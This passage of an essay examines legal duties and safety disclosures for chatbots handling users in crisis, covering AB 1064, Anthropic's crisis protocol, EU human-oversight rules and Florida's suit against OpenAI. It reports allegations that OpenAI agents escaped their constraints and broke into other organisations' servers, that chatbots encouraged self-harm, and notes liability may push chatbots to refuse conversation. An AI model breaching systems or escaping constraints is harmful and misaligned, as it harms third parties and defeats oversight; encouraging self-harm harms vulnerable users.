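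California considered a true duty to achieve a result. AB 1064, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. No finite test can show that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply, and a company that honestly reported even a small failure rate could have provided evidence for keeping its chatbot from children. In a veto message quoted in a California Legislature analysis, the governor called such harmful interactions abhorrent but sought protection that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". A duty to keep failures below a numerical limit would avoid that problem, but someone would have to choose the limit.

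### What one published protocol contains

These laws lead companies to produce documents like Anthropic's crisis protocol, which outlines the training, automated detection and helpline banner that the company had described in December 2025. The detection also reacts when a user asks how to help someone else or writes fiction centred on suicide. Anthropic adds that Claude isn't a substitute for professional care and that the company has separate procedures for concerns reported by users or third parties.

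This information is useful to users, who can learn that the banner leads to outside services, and to developers, who can see that the described detection applies to Anthropic's own app. The wording is restrained. The statement that the app "is instructed to display" a banner describes a design rule, and the company never promises not to abandon anyone.

The protocol answers few of the six questions. It gives no miss rate, no false-alarm rate and no number of banners shown, and it doesn't name the model or classifier version it covers. Anthropic writes that its detection systems are "regularly evaluated", but doesn't say by whom, how often or with what result. It calls its approach evidence-based but doesn't identify the frameworks behind it. The protocol links to the December 2025 post, which gives test scores for the model's replies, but those scores don't measure how often the classifier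 misses a user in crisis.

The protocol's statement that helpline staff "can provide immediate assistance" by phone, text or chat goes further than the evidence. In the worst month for America's 988 line, people who texted waited over 12 minutes on average. Saying "You may have to wait, especially by text" would be more accurate and might stop someone from giving up.

### Human oversight in the EU

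Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. This requirement will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The provider's duty is to make these functions available, so a dashboard on which a trained counsellor can read flagged chats and correct the software could largely meet it, even if the counsellor misses one case in ten.

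Other articles of the Act require some evidence. Providers must assess the oversight measures in their technical documentation and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't specify how often an overseer must catch a mistake. A regulator could argue that "effectively" requires data from drills or real cases. Ben Green wanted agencies to provide this kind of proof before they relied on human oversight. A provider could reply that a well-designed interface and trained staff are enough.

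Most consumer chatbots probably won't count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating emergency calls and triaging emergency patients, but not general conversation. Some medical devices are also high-risk. If the invented service began ranking people by how urgently they needed an ambulance, its lawyers would have to reassess whether it was high-risk.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

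On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in what the state called the first such suit by a state. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports allegations that the company ignored warnings and released a product that encourages harm, including self-harm, "while falsely assuring users it was safe". Florida sued under its law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office) says the state seeks damages and an end to the alleged practices.

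According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", and the reply "Not so". How a court reads that phrase matters, because as a description of how engineers worked, it could be true even if the product often fails. Florida treats it as an assurance to parents about how the product behaves.

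OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to its parental controls, age-detection tools and continuing work on safety, and called the tragedies in the lawsuit deeply serious, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues*. Describing what it has built answers the charge that the company did nothing, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards work or what parents understood from the page.

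On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The state also wants limits on how ChatGPT operates in Florida, and cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and broke into other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The request is part of the June case and was still pending on 29 September (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*), and Florida's allegations remain unproven.

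A disclaimer may not keep a company out of court either. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024, sued Character.AI over his months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Subramanian notes that the site had displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. Neither Setzer nor his family could have known what the chatbot would do if he was in danger just from knowing that it was software.

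### Whether liability makes companies say less

A company lawyer who reads Florida's complaint might well advise deleting every sentence about safety. Being candid about dangers carries risks, as does boasting about safety. According to LBC, Florida uses OpenAI's own documents to argue that Altman knew about dangers, and OpenAI had published an account of its agents breaking into another company's systems in July. An engineer who expects a plaintiff to quote the next risk report may write a vaguer one, or not write it at all.

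Outsiders would know less if that happened. They know that safeguards can weaken in long conversations partly because OpenAI admitted it, and they know about Claude's 60% score because Anthropic published it. Companies might also drop "never" from their internal design rules, along with the duty to investigate each failure. Fear of liability can affect the product too. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* argues that undefined legal terms will lead to litigation and encourage restrictions broad enough to affect harmless conversations. In a crisis service, the chatbot with the least legal risk for the company might be one that shows a hotline number and refuses to talk.

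The first reason to hold companies to their claims is that users cannot check them. Someone who believes that a chatbot will bring help may not ring a friend, and will discover the mistake when it is hardest to do anything about it. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported relying on AI more than those who had not, and reported more AI behaviour that made harm easier. The company gains customers from a reassuring claim, so it seems fair that it should pay to find out whether the claim is true.

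Dutta Roy (2026), in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, would require stronger evidence the closer a system comes to crisis response. He also wants an independent council, including people with lived experience, to oversee audits of failed escalations, with public reporting and the power to delay a launch. Under that standard, OpenAI would have to publish how often it meets its goal of reviewing Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour.

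The user's side has the stronger argument about reassuring claims, though the companies have the stronger one about disclosing failures. The reasonable-basis rule distinguishes the two to some extent, because it penalises claims that go beyond their evidence. A company can defend "the software missed 6 of 300" much more easily than "never". But saying nothing is still the safest option under the rule, and a company that is the only one to publish its failures will look worse than competitors that hide theirs.

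Requiring every operator to publish the same few figures would remove that disadvantage. A crisis service could report the miss rate in a random sample of conversations and the share of users who waited too long to reach a person, and explain how it measured each. Lawmakers could also specify that a published failure rate does not by itself prove negligence. That protection would have to be narrow, because a family harmed by a chatbot may need the same figure to show that the company knew about a fault and did not fix it.

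Both sides are guessing about behaviour that can be studied. Researchers could compare what companies publish before and after a major lawsuit. They could also show different versions of a safety claim to volunteers who are not in crisis and ask whom they would contact first on a bad night. If "we never abandon a user in crisis" led fewer of them to name a friend or a helpline, companies would have a reason to drop the sentence whatever the courts decide.
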